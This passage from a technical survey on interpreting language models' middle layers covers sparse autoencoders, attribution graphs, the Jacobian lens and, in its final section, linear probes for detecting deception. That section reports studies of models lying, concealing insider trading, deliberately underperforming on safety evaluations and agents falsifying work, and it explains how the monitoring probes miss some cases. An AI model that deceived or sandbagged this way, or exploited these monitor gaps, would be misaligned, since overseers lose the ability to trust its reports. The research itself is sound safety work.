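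Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations lie on a smooth surface with $m$ dimensions and the SAE has $K \le m$ active latents, an accurate SAE must give different codes to some activations that are arbitrarily close together. The SAE therefore breaks one continuous quantity into pieces, as the crosscoder did with the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This part of the obstacle comes from the tool, because a method designed to find curves or surfaces could describe the quantity as a whole.

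The theorem may rarely apply to a whole activation, since SAEs typically have 20 to 200 active latents and Cheng and colleagues' estimates are on the order of ten. It could still apply to a single feature if the SAE uses only one or two latents for it. But such features also occur before the middle layers, since the character count already forms a curve in the first two layers. Multi-dimensional features can explain why SAEs fragment some quantities, but they explain a difference between early and middle layers only if they become more common with depth, which has not been shown.

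### Latents that are active all the time

Some SAE latents are active on a large share of tokens, which seems to defeat the purpose of a sparse dictionary. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied these dense latents, defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens, in Gemma 2 2B. To test whether the SAE creates dense latents, they removed the directions of one SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents come from a specific part of the residual stream. The test was at layer 25, the model's last, so it is only indirect evidence about the middle layers.

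Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. The quantity is in the model, but the SAE introduces the split.

Dense latents represent different things at different depths. Before layer 10, many track how far the current token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. Others in the early layers separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words. In the last layer, some raise the scores of all tokens that start with a given letter, and a few help control how confident the model's prediction is. The share of latents that are dense hardly changes between layers 5 and 23, so their number can't explain why middle layers would be harder to interpret than others.

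The dense latents in the middle layers are the hardest to interpret. Some of them seem to track whatever the text is currently about, so their meaning changes from one text to the next. For example, in one text, a pair of latents at layer 12 separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference.

Sun and colleagues tested this by pushing the activation towards one latent of a pair or the other while the model continued a text. A language model then judged which latent's example passages the continuation resembled. For the 11 most successful pairs, from layers 12 to 17, it rated 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53–80% when they came from other texts.

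If this interpretation is right, no fixed label can describe such a latent, however well the SAE is trained. The difficulty would come from the model itself and from the practice of giving each latent one description. However, the researchers could not rule out that these latents represent a general property that is hard to put into words, and they explained fewer than half of the dense latents.

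### SAEs treat every token separately

The SAE training loss is a sum over tokens, and no term in it connects one token with the next. Shuffling all the activations in the training data would leave it unchanged. Lubana and colleagues express this as an assumption about probabilities. Minimising the loss amounts to finding the most likely latents $z_1, \dots, z_T$ for a text under the prior

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T}\exp\left(-\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(z_t)\right)$$

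where $\mathcal{R}$ is the sparsity penalty. A product of separate factors means that the latents at one token reveal nothing about those at the next.

The activation at one token can be closely related to those at earlier tokens. Lubana and colleagues found that a combination of the activations at the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance at the current one. In a residual stream with 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma 2 2B's, 500 unrelated directions would capture only about 22%.

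An SAE can still learn a latent for the topic, because the activation at each token already contains information from earlier tokens. But its loss doesn't favour a latent that stays active throughout a paragraph over several that switch on and off. At least three groups have tried to change this.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, assign 20% of the latents to high-level features and the rest to details. They then add a term that rewards the high-level latents for being similar at neighbouring tokens. For a batch of $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens, it is

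$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\, s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\, s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

plus the same expression with the two tokens' roles swapped. Here $z$ holds only the high-level latents and $s$ is the cosine similarity. The denominator compares each token with tokens from other texts, so the SAE can't satisfy this term by making the latents the same everywhere.

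Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part that an attention layer predicts from earlier tokens and a new part that an ordinary SAE encodes. Luo and colleagues give each latent a memory instead. If $a_j^{(t)}$ is latent $j$'s strength at token $t$, the decoder uses

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\,h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}$$

and training sets a separate $\lambda_j$ for each latent. With $\lambda_j = 0.9$, the memory of a single activation halves in about 7 tokens, and with 0.99 in about 69.

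None of these changes clearly improves reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues' method explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as a BatchTopK SAE, an ordinary design that fixes the average number of active latents but lets the number vary between tokens. Luo and colleagues compared their method and Temporal SAEs with two ordinary designs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. "Slow" and "fast" refer to the Temporal SAE's high-level and detail latents, respectively. For the Persistent SAE, they refer to the 1% of latents with the longest memory and the 50% with the shortest.

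| SAE | Explained variance | Interpretability score, all latents | Slow latents | Fast latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.87 | – | – |
| Matryoshka | 0.72 | 0.89 | – | – |
| Temporal | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Persistent | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The new method's gains are in what its latents represent. Lubana and colleagues separated the slowly and quickly changing parts of the activations and scored the latents' similarity to each from 0 to 1. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 for the slow part and 0.54 for the fast part, while the predictable part of the new method scored 0.75 for the slow part. It also grouped the tokens of a story by event, whereas ordinary SAEs mostly grouped them by word. However, the predictable part isn't sparse, and sparsity was supposed to make SAEs readable. Luo and colleagues also estimate that its attention layer adds about a billion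 parameters.

Bhalla and colleagues found that probes on Temporal SAEs identified a question's subject more accurately, with little or no loss on parts of speech. When they replaced their contrastive term with a simple penalty on changes between tokens, accuracy on the subject fell by 7 percentage points in Pythia-160M. They also found that the high-level latents changed more smoothly than the others in both models they tested. Luo and colleagues, who trained their own Temporal SAEs, confirmed this for Gemma 2 2B but found the opposite for Pythia-160M.

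Luo and colleagues also ran a practical test with prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. They ran transcripts of another model's work through Gemma 2 2B and trained a probe on its latents at the end of the suspicious text. Fast latents and ordinary SAEs gave the strongest signal there. Up to 350 tokens later, their accuracy had fallen towards chance, while the slow latents still carried a clearer signal. The transcripts included only failed attacks, so the probe couldn't simply detect the agent's harmful actions.

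The slow latents had the lowest interpretability scores in the table, even though they seem to carry information about context. This may be partly because the score measures a latent's strength at individual tokens, not its memory. If middle layers have more slow features, the same bias could lower those layers' scores even if their features are no harder to understand.

The assumption that tokens are independent is a limitation of the SAE, since a different SAE can recover more contextual information from the same activations. The assumption probably explains little of the reconstruction error, because removing it barely changes that error. All three groups studied only one layer per model, in the middle or later, so it's unknown whether their methods help more at those layers than in early ones.

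### Following a latent from one layer to the next

An explanation of a middle layer should also show where its features come from. A feature could pass through a layer unchanged, combine with others, or be replaced by a new one.

In Cagnetta and Acevedo's synthetic text, the pair that has just ended at the fourth token accounts for 95% of the variance in layer 1. In layer 2, the whole group of four accounts for 99%, and the pair's share falls to 0.4%. At the third token, where the group is still incomplete, layer 2 keeps the first pair (49%) alongside the current token (34%). Features therefore stay until the model has combined them into something larger, and then largely disappear. By layer 5, predictions have replaced most of the long-lasting symbols.

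Real models seem to discard less. The current token remains strongly represented at every depth, and in Cheng and colleagues' probes, information about which words were in the passage declined during the peak in dimension and then partly recovered. The dense latents of Gemma 2 2B do change between early and middle layers. They span similar directions across layers 0 to 4 and again across layers 10 to 22, but the two groups differ from each other, and the last few layers differ from both.

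Following individual latents is harder because each layer usually has its own SAE, with its own numbering. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) pairs the latents of two layers one to one, making the encoder and decoder weights of each pair as similar as possible. It links distant layers by chaining the pairings across the layers between them, and hypothesizes that these chains get less accurate with distance. For example, if 95% of the matches are right at each step and errors never cancel, only 46% of the chains are still right after 15 steps. A one-to-one pairing also can't show two latents combining into one, which is the change that matters most in the synthetic text.

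*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) scores the similarity between pairs of latents in neighbouring layers. A latent for brands such as HTC at layer 2 and one for computer brands and components at layer 3 scored 0.579. A latent for "cantonment" at layer 1 and one for "Cantonese" at layer 2 scored 0.458, so some similarity may reflect spelling more than meaning. A latent for hats at layer 0 and one for university names at layer 1 scored only 0.129.

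Many latents seem to carry over between layers, since *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) notes that separate SAEs for each layer often learn redundant features. When latents from separate SAEs match poorly across layers, the model could have replaced a feature, or the two SAEs could have divided the same information differently. Matching two SAEs trained on the *same* layer would show how much mismatch comes from the SAEs themselves. Crosscoders avoid the matching problem by using one dictionary for several layers.

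## Can planning be traced through the middle layers?

Matching separate SAEs across layers gives only a rough picture of how one feature leads to another. Two newer methods avoid this matching. Attribution graphs use one dictionary for the whole model, and in 2025 researchers at Anthropic used them to show that a model can choose a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. The J-lens, from 2026, needs no dictionary and works best in the middle layers. Together, these methods are the strongest evidence that people can interpret the middle layers, although each covers only a small part of what happens there.

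### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start by training a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE copies an activation, while a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, so it can stand in for a step of the computation. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the latents' strengths $a^\ell$ and the predicted output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

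$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,a^k$$

where JumpReLU sets every strength below a threshold to zero. The training loss adds up the squared prediction errors over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most latents inactive.

Replacing every MLP with these predictions gives the *replacement model*. For an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million latents, and its replacement model agreed with the original on the next token in half of the tests. The tests covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones. Errors from early layers feed into later ones and can grow.

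To explain the model's output on a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model. At each layer and token, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the replacement model's prediction, and they hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model, but only because of these corrections. Each added difference appears in the graph as an *error node*, which affects later nodes but has no inputs and no label.

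With attention fixed, the input to each latent is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of latent $s$ to latent $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of the direct paths between them. Suppose a latent for Texas has a strength of 5 and a weight of 0.4 on a latent that promotes "Austin". It contributes 2. If latents for capital cities contribute 1 and an error node contributes 1, the total is 4, and a quarter of it has no explanation.

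A full graph can have millions of these connections. The researchers typically prune nine tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, and then group latents with related meanings by hand. As with SAEs, the latents in the middle layers take the most work to label. Since the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers finally change the same latents in the original model and check that the effects match.

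### A rhyme planned at the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million latents. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, as a model trained to predict one token at a time could do.

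Working back from "rabbit", they found much of the circuit at the newline token between the two lines. Latents at "it" activated latents for words that rhyme with "it". These in turn activated latents for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. The candidates' latents then fed into latents at the end of the line that promote "rabbit" as the next token.

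The researchers tested this by suppressing the latents for both candidate words and activating one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the last word of the line only when they did it at the newline, so the latents don't simply push the model towards a word wherever they are active.

The plan also affected the words on the way to the rhyme. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" latents at the newline promoted comparison latents, which tend to be active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote words leading up to "habit" instead. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the injected plan overrode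 the task of rhyming.

The 70% figure shows that these latents can control the ending, but it doesn't measure how often the model plans without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked a latent for the planned word, or the model may have improvised.

The plan was located by its position in the text, and attribution graphs are not a very good guide to its depth. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step path of latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into latents at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but a computation that continues through the middle layers can look as if it happened near the input.

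Another case from the same study does involve the middle layers. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, a group of latents for antonyms was active in the middle layers at the last token. When the researchers replaced these with latents for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. The new latents had to be about six times as strong as they were on the English prompt, which suggests that the graph had missed part of the mechanism. More generally, latents at the beginning and end of the model tended to be specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often active on translations of the same text.

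### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among the successes. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, with 235 latents active per token. For the 18-layer model, the error was about 11.5%, with 88 active. Both errors are averages over all layers, so they don't show whether the middle layers are harder to replace than the early ones.

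Reconstruction errors matter more when an explanation has many steps. For a representative prompt, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest came from error nodes. With a separate transcoder at each layer, they could trace only 37%.

They also changed activations in both the corrected replacement model and the original model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over the following layers. The graphs are therefore least reliable for long chains of causes, including any that start near the input and run through all the middle layers.

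Holding attention fixed leaves another gap, because a graph can then show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a latent that is active on the correct option, without explaining how the model identified 1945 as correct. Likewise, the rhyme circuit shows the plan reaching the end of the line from the newline, but not why the model attends to the newline.

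The method can fail completely on unusual inputs. The model refused a request for malware written with jumbled letters and capitals, but the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes.

### Planning in open models

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since built their own attribution graphs and published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* repeats the procedure on a small, well-defined case.

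One objection, raised on a project page on Manifund, a research funding site, is that the evidence that Claude plans rhymes came from a single prompt. This is fair for the full circuit, though the injection test covered 25 poems. The project led to *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), which proposes much simpler tests for implicit planning and applies them to rhymes and question answering. The paper defines implicit planning as a model selecting the next token in preparation for a later one that it predicts.

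The project started from an earlier finding that adding a fixed vector to a model's activations works well for making it rhyme with a chosen family of sounds. Adding a vector is much easier to try on many models than tracing a circuit, but it shows less, because a model could keep track of the required sound and still choose the word only at the end of the line. The effect is evidence of planning only if the vector also changes the words before the rhyme.

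### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens starts from a question about cause and effect. If the activation at one layer and token changed slightly, what would the model become more likely to say, at this token or later? For a very small change the answer is a matrix of slopes, called a Jacobian. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average this matrix over token positions and 1,000 short texts:

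$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\mathrm{final},t'}$ is the final one at the same token or a later one. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual last step:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,h_\ell)\big)$$

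The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers look at the highest ones.

Averaging separates a general tendency from an effect specific to one context. Suppose moving the activation one unit along some direction raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another. The average is 2, so this direction counts as evidence for "spider". If another direction raises the score by 2 in one text and lowers it by 2 in the next, the average is zero and it gets no weight in the J-lens.

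Two older methods produce similar lists of words. The logit lens skips the correction and applies the model's last step directly to the middle layer, which is equivalent to setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix. The tuned lens learns a correction by predicting the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer too early. On a question that required identifying Mars to reach the answer "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth onwards, and the logit lens gave uninterpretable fragments before 58% depth.

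In one arithmetic problem, the J-lens showed both intermediate results and the answer in order. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. They applied the J-lens to the last token at each of 25 evenly spaced layers. No intermediate result ranked highly in the first third of the model. The number 21 reached the top at about 71% depth, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

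The researchers checked this order without using the J-lens. They took the average activation over prompts where the first result was some other number, subtracted the average over prompts where it was 21, and added the difference at one layer at a time. This changed the answer only around 71% depth. The same test for the second result changed the answer around 79% depth. The J-lens had therefore detected each number at about the depth where the model uses it.

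The J-lens gives separate evidence for rhyme planning. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," it showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model went on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight." Replacing "fight" with "light" in the activations made the line end in "morning light" instead. The change from "coming" to "morning" matters because the model wrote that word before the rhyme.

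### From 38% to 92% of the model's depth

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues first compared the J-lens directions of different layers to find where J-lens readings are useful. They found three blocks, covering roughly the first third of the layers, a long middle stretch and the last few. Four other measures gave about the same boundaries, near 38% and 92% depth.

| Measure | First third | About 38% to 92% | Last few layers |
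|---|---|---|---|
| How often a top reading matches the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly rising | Jumps |
| How sharply the scores concentrate on a few tokens (excess kurtosis) | No more than chance | Higher | Falls |
| How long the top reading persists across neighbouring tokens | About chance | Longest | Falls towards chance |
| Share of the residual stream's dimensions that the J-lens directions cover | Small | Much larger | Larger still |

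In the middle layers, the J-lens readings are specific and last for several tokens without simply predicting the next one. We would expect this if these layers hold information about the context. But all four measures come from the J-lens itself, so we can't use them to determine whether the early layers lack such content or the J-lens fails to read it.

To look for a change without relying on the J-lens, the researchers blended the embeddings of two country names and put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, a blend of 30% one country and 70% the other gave an activation about 30% of the way between the two. From about 38% depth, the activation was close to one country or the other, and it switched abruptly when the blend passed a threshold. Most of this sharpening happened between 21% and 42% depth. Something seems to change in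 the model near the start of the useful range, but this doesn't show that the earlier layers hold nothing worth reading.

The J-lens can give a blank reading in the early layers even when a nameable concept is present. Its Jacobian is a linear approximation of how each layer affects the last one, and that approximation spans the most layers when it starts near the input. The early-layer J-lens directions also occupy a small part of the space, so they distinguish poorly between words. In the very first layers, the J-lens doesn't rank a country's name highly even at the name itself, where the activation certainly identifies the token.

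Alternatively, concepts in this form may take several layers to build. The researchers leave the question open. Either way, anyone who had tested the J-lens only on the first third of a model would probably have given up on it.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

A J-lens reading might show a word that plays no part in the model's reasoning. To test this, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used prompts with an unstated intermediate step. One was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word.

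They then exchanged the strengths of two J-lens directions. If $V$ is a matrix containing the directions for "spider" and "ant", and $V^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, the new activation is

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^\dagger h$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. If "spider" had a strength of 5 and "ant" a strength of 0.5, they become 0.5 and 5, and the rest of the activation stays the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

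Over 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percentage points of depth earlier than swapping the answer. This is evidence that swapping the animal doesn't change the answer merely because the direction for "spider" already contains some of "8". If it did, both swaps should work at the same depth.

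Replacing "France" with "China" also changed the answers to three kinds of question, about the capital, the language and the continent. But across four types of concept, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 cases, while no number swaps did. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept had appeared only weakly in the J-lens, so the model may represent small numbers in some other form.

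Some computations seem to bypass these directions. One example is the character count that Claude models use to break lines. When the model was continuing a text, numbers hardly ever appeared in the J-lens readings, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model has the count in both cases, but only the question puts it into a form that the J-lens can detect. The J-lens could miss a routine plan for the same reason.

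### Less than a tenth of the variance

At each layer and token in the useful range, about 25 J-lens directions are typically active above chance. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of activations that can be formed by combining a few of these directions. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random directions would explain.

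This small part has a large effect on some tasks. The researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model still judged sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions almost as well as before.

The researchers also split the model's representation of each intermediate concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part carried only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest changed the answer on 28%, and on just 6% when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

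An SAE can have a low FVU and still lose information that later layers need, which could include the J-space. Suppose the J-space holds 8% of a layer's variance and is uncorrelated with the rest. An SAE that replaces the J-space with its average and reconstructs everything else perfectly would have an FVU of only 0.08. If 25 directions share the 8% equally, losing just the "spider" direction would raise the FVU by about 0.003.

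The evidence suggests that real SAEs capture at least some of this content. In Sonnet 4.5, the share of SAE latents closely aligned with a few J-lens directions starts to rise near the beginning of the useful range and peaks at about 15% of the dictionary, not counting latents that mostly predict the next token. These latents are also stronger than average when active, which makes the SAE more likely to learn them. But nobody has measured how much of the J-space's contribution to reasoning survives an SAE's reconstruction.

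The J-lens can identify only concepts that are single tokens, so "photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot". It also produces a list of words without showing how they relate, so a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model has connected the number to the animal.

### An outside review and a test on Qwen

Anthropic invited a public review of this work. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts the central claim that models keep some intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. The reviewer was less convinced by the finer details and expected some not to hold in other models.

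The reviewer, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, also tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They averaged over only 25 short texts, which was probably enough because the original study had found that averaging over ten already outperformed the two older lenses.

| Experiment | Claude models | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of similar layers | Three | Four or five, overlapping and less clean |
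| Changing which item the model says it thought of | Strong effect | Weak but positive |
| Intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts | Found, with causal effects | Replicated |
| Intermediate facts in two-step questions | Swaps work up to 70% of the time | Swaps work, but swapping the answer works better |
| Planned rhymes | Found, with causal effects | Not replicated |
| Intermediate results in arithmetic | Appear in order | Not replicated |

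On two-step questions, the evidence that the model first identifies an intermediate answer is weaker for Qwen than for Claude. The reviewer suggests that the model might represent Paris as roughly "France" plus a direction for capital cities. It could then combine a general sense of France with the need for a capital, without first identifying the country. In Claude, swapping the intermediate answer and swapping the final answer work at different depths, which is evidence against this. In Qwen, swapping the final answer was always at least as effective as swapping the intermediate one, perhaps because the questions were too easy and used closely related pairs such as France and Paris.

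The failed rhyme test matters more for planning. The reviewer found the "fight" and "light" experiment in Claude convincing, and thought the test could have failed in Qwen because of a mistake in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. But for now, the J-lens evidence for planned rhymes comes only from Anthropic's models, whose weights outsiders can't examine.

### Finding the variables without the algorithm

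The reviewer also distinguishes finding a model's variables from explaining the algorithm that uses them, and says the J-lens does only the first. In the arithmetic problem, the J-lens shows that the model computed 21, 42 and 49, but not how it added 4 and 17.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried to get further by building an attribution graph from J-lens directions, this time for Sonnet 4.5. The graph shows 21 and a concept of "doubled" both contributing to 42. When they swapped "doubled" for "tripled", the model answered 70, which is $21 \times 3 + 7$. Swapping 21 for 63 made 133 much more likely, while swapping 42 for 63 made 70 more likely. The effect of 63 therefore depended on which number it replaced, as expected if the model carries out the remaining steps.

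The graph did not show how the model did the first addition, 17 + 4. The node for 21 received some input from "seventeen" and some from unnamed parts of the activation, but none from the 4. Replacing either number with another had almost no effect. Most of the influence on the output went through unnamed nodes, so the graph as a whole is much less complete than graphs built from a transcoder.

Combining the two methods sometimes reveals a step of the algorithm. The researchers applied the J-lens to the input and output sides of individual transcoder latents. For one latent, the input side gave the word for water in several languages, along with common French words, and the output side gave "eau". This latent evidently helps translate the concept into French. But this is one small operation, and nobody has put together enough of them to explain how a model selects a rhyme.

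In Qwen, the reviewer's group found readings that might refer to a process rather than an intermediate result. Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared after ambiguous sentences, puns and the first lines of poems, often shortly before words such as "song" or "poem". Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model less likely to identify a pun or continue a rhyme, but steering at any single position didn't work, and removing their directions had little effect. The tokens could be part of how Qwen resolves an ambiguity, or just a sign that it has encountered one.

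## Can deception be detected in the middle layers?

The J-lens and attribution graphs recover parts of what a model represents and computes. Detecting deception requires much less. A monitor needs only one number per response, higher when the model is lying, and can ignore everything else in the activation. The usual tool is a linear probe, which scores an activation $h$ as

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

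where $w$ is a learned direction, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A probe can therefore work in a layer that SAEs reconstruct badly. But training will settle on any direction that separates the examples, and the probe's output doesn't show whether that direction has anything to do with lying.

### Probes trained on instructed lies

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). It was trained on pairs of replies in which the model states the same fact in identical words, once after being told to pretend to be honest and once after being told to pretend to be deceptive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), who build on this method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that the training leaves out the last five tokens of each reply. For example,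 the probe gets the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the words that make the statement true or false, so it has to learn from the effect of the instruction. The original probe had an AUROC above 0.96 in tests of behaviors such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) reproduced the probe at layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B. The probe had an AUROC of 0.963 and caught 86.7% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%. The model has 80 layers, so this probe succeeded at a layer about 28% of the way through, before the middle layers.

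The detection rate depends on where researchers set the threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, replicated the original work and found a discrepancy in the code that sets it. Correcting this lowered the reported detection rate from at least 96% to 73.2%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Even at that rate, most alarms can be false if lies are rare. If 100 of 100,000 replies were deceptive, the corrected probe would flag about 73 of them and 999 honest replies, so 93% of its alarms would be false.

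AUROC can hide this problem because it measures how well a probe ranks replies across all thresholds. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe at layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash on transcripts in which AI agents falsified something. The AUROC was 0.979, but the probe caught only 56.8% of the cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. The agents were Gemini models, and GLM only processed their transcripts. The probe therefore detected signs of deception in another model's text, which is easier to arrange than detecting deception in the deceiving model's own activations.

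### Which layer works best?

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the tokens and the layer. The choice of layer explained 2.7% of the variation in performance, while the wording of the instructions explained 70.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 5.8% and 71.0%. The three Gemma layers were 20, 25 and 31 out of 42, so the result shows only that depth matters little between about 50% and 76% of the way through the model. Probes on an early layer might still perform much worse.

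In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared an early layer with a middle one in Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. They trained probes on one collection of lies and tested them on four others, taken from the Liars' Bench benchmark. To estimate a ceiling for each test, they asked the model whether its last response was deceptive and trained a new probe on its activations, using half of the test data. The table gives AUROCs. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

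| What the model lies about | Probe, 20% depth | Probe, 66% depth | Ceiling, 20% depth | Ceiling, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, in a game where it has to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

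The deeper layer is better for detecting the first two kinds of lie, much worse for the third, and useless for the fourth. The ceilings hardly depend on depth, so information that separates lies from honest replies is already present at 20% depth, although it may be about the topic or the wording rather than the lie.

The best depth also differs between models. Casademunt and colleagues searched over layers and chose layer 47 for Qwen3 32B, roughly three quarters of the way through the model, and layer 20 for Qwen3 VL 8B, just over halfway through.

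*Rift* (2026) trained probes on lies about geography and tested them on lies about science, in a small Qwen model. AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer and lowest at the last. Success at every layer is reason for some suspicion, and the paper warns that the probes may have learned to recognise the template that produced the lies. This would explain the high scores in the earliest layers, because a template is a pattern in the prompt's wording, which a model can represent without many layers.

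### Why probes fail on new kinds of lie

A probe can fail in a new setting because the layer lacks the information or because the probe learned the wrong direction. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) distinguished between these explanations at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, about halfway through the model. They chose this layer because probes there had transferred best in an earlier analysis.

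Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-played deception. It scored 0.874 when the model denied insider trading under questioning, 0.706 when the model wrote a report about its trades, and only 0.606 when the model deliberately underperformed. A second probe, trained on examples of underperformance, scored 0.869 on that task, even though they restricted the probe to the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. Those directions therefore contained information about underperformance that the first probe had missed.

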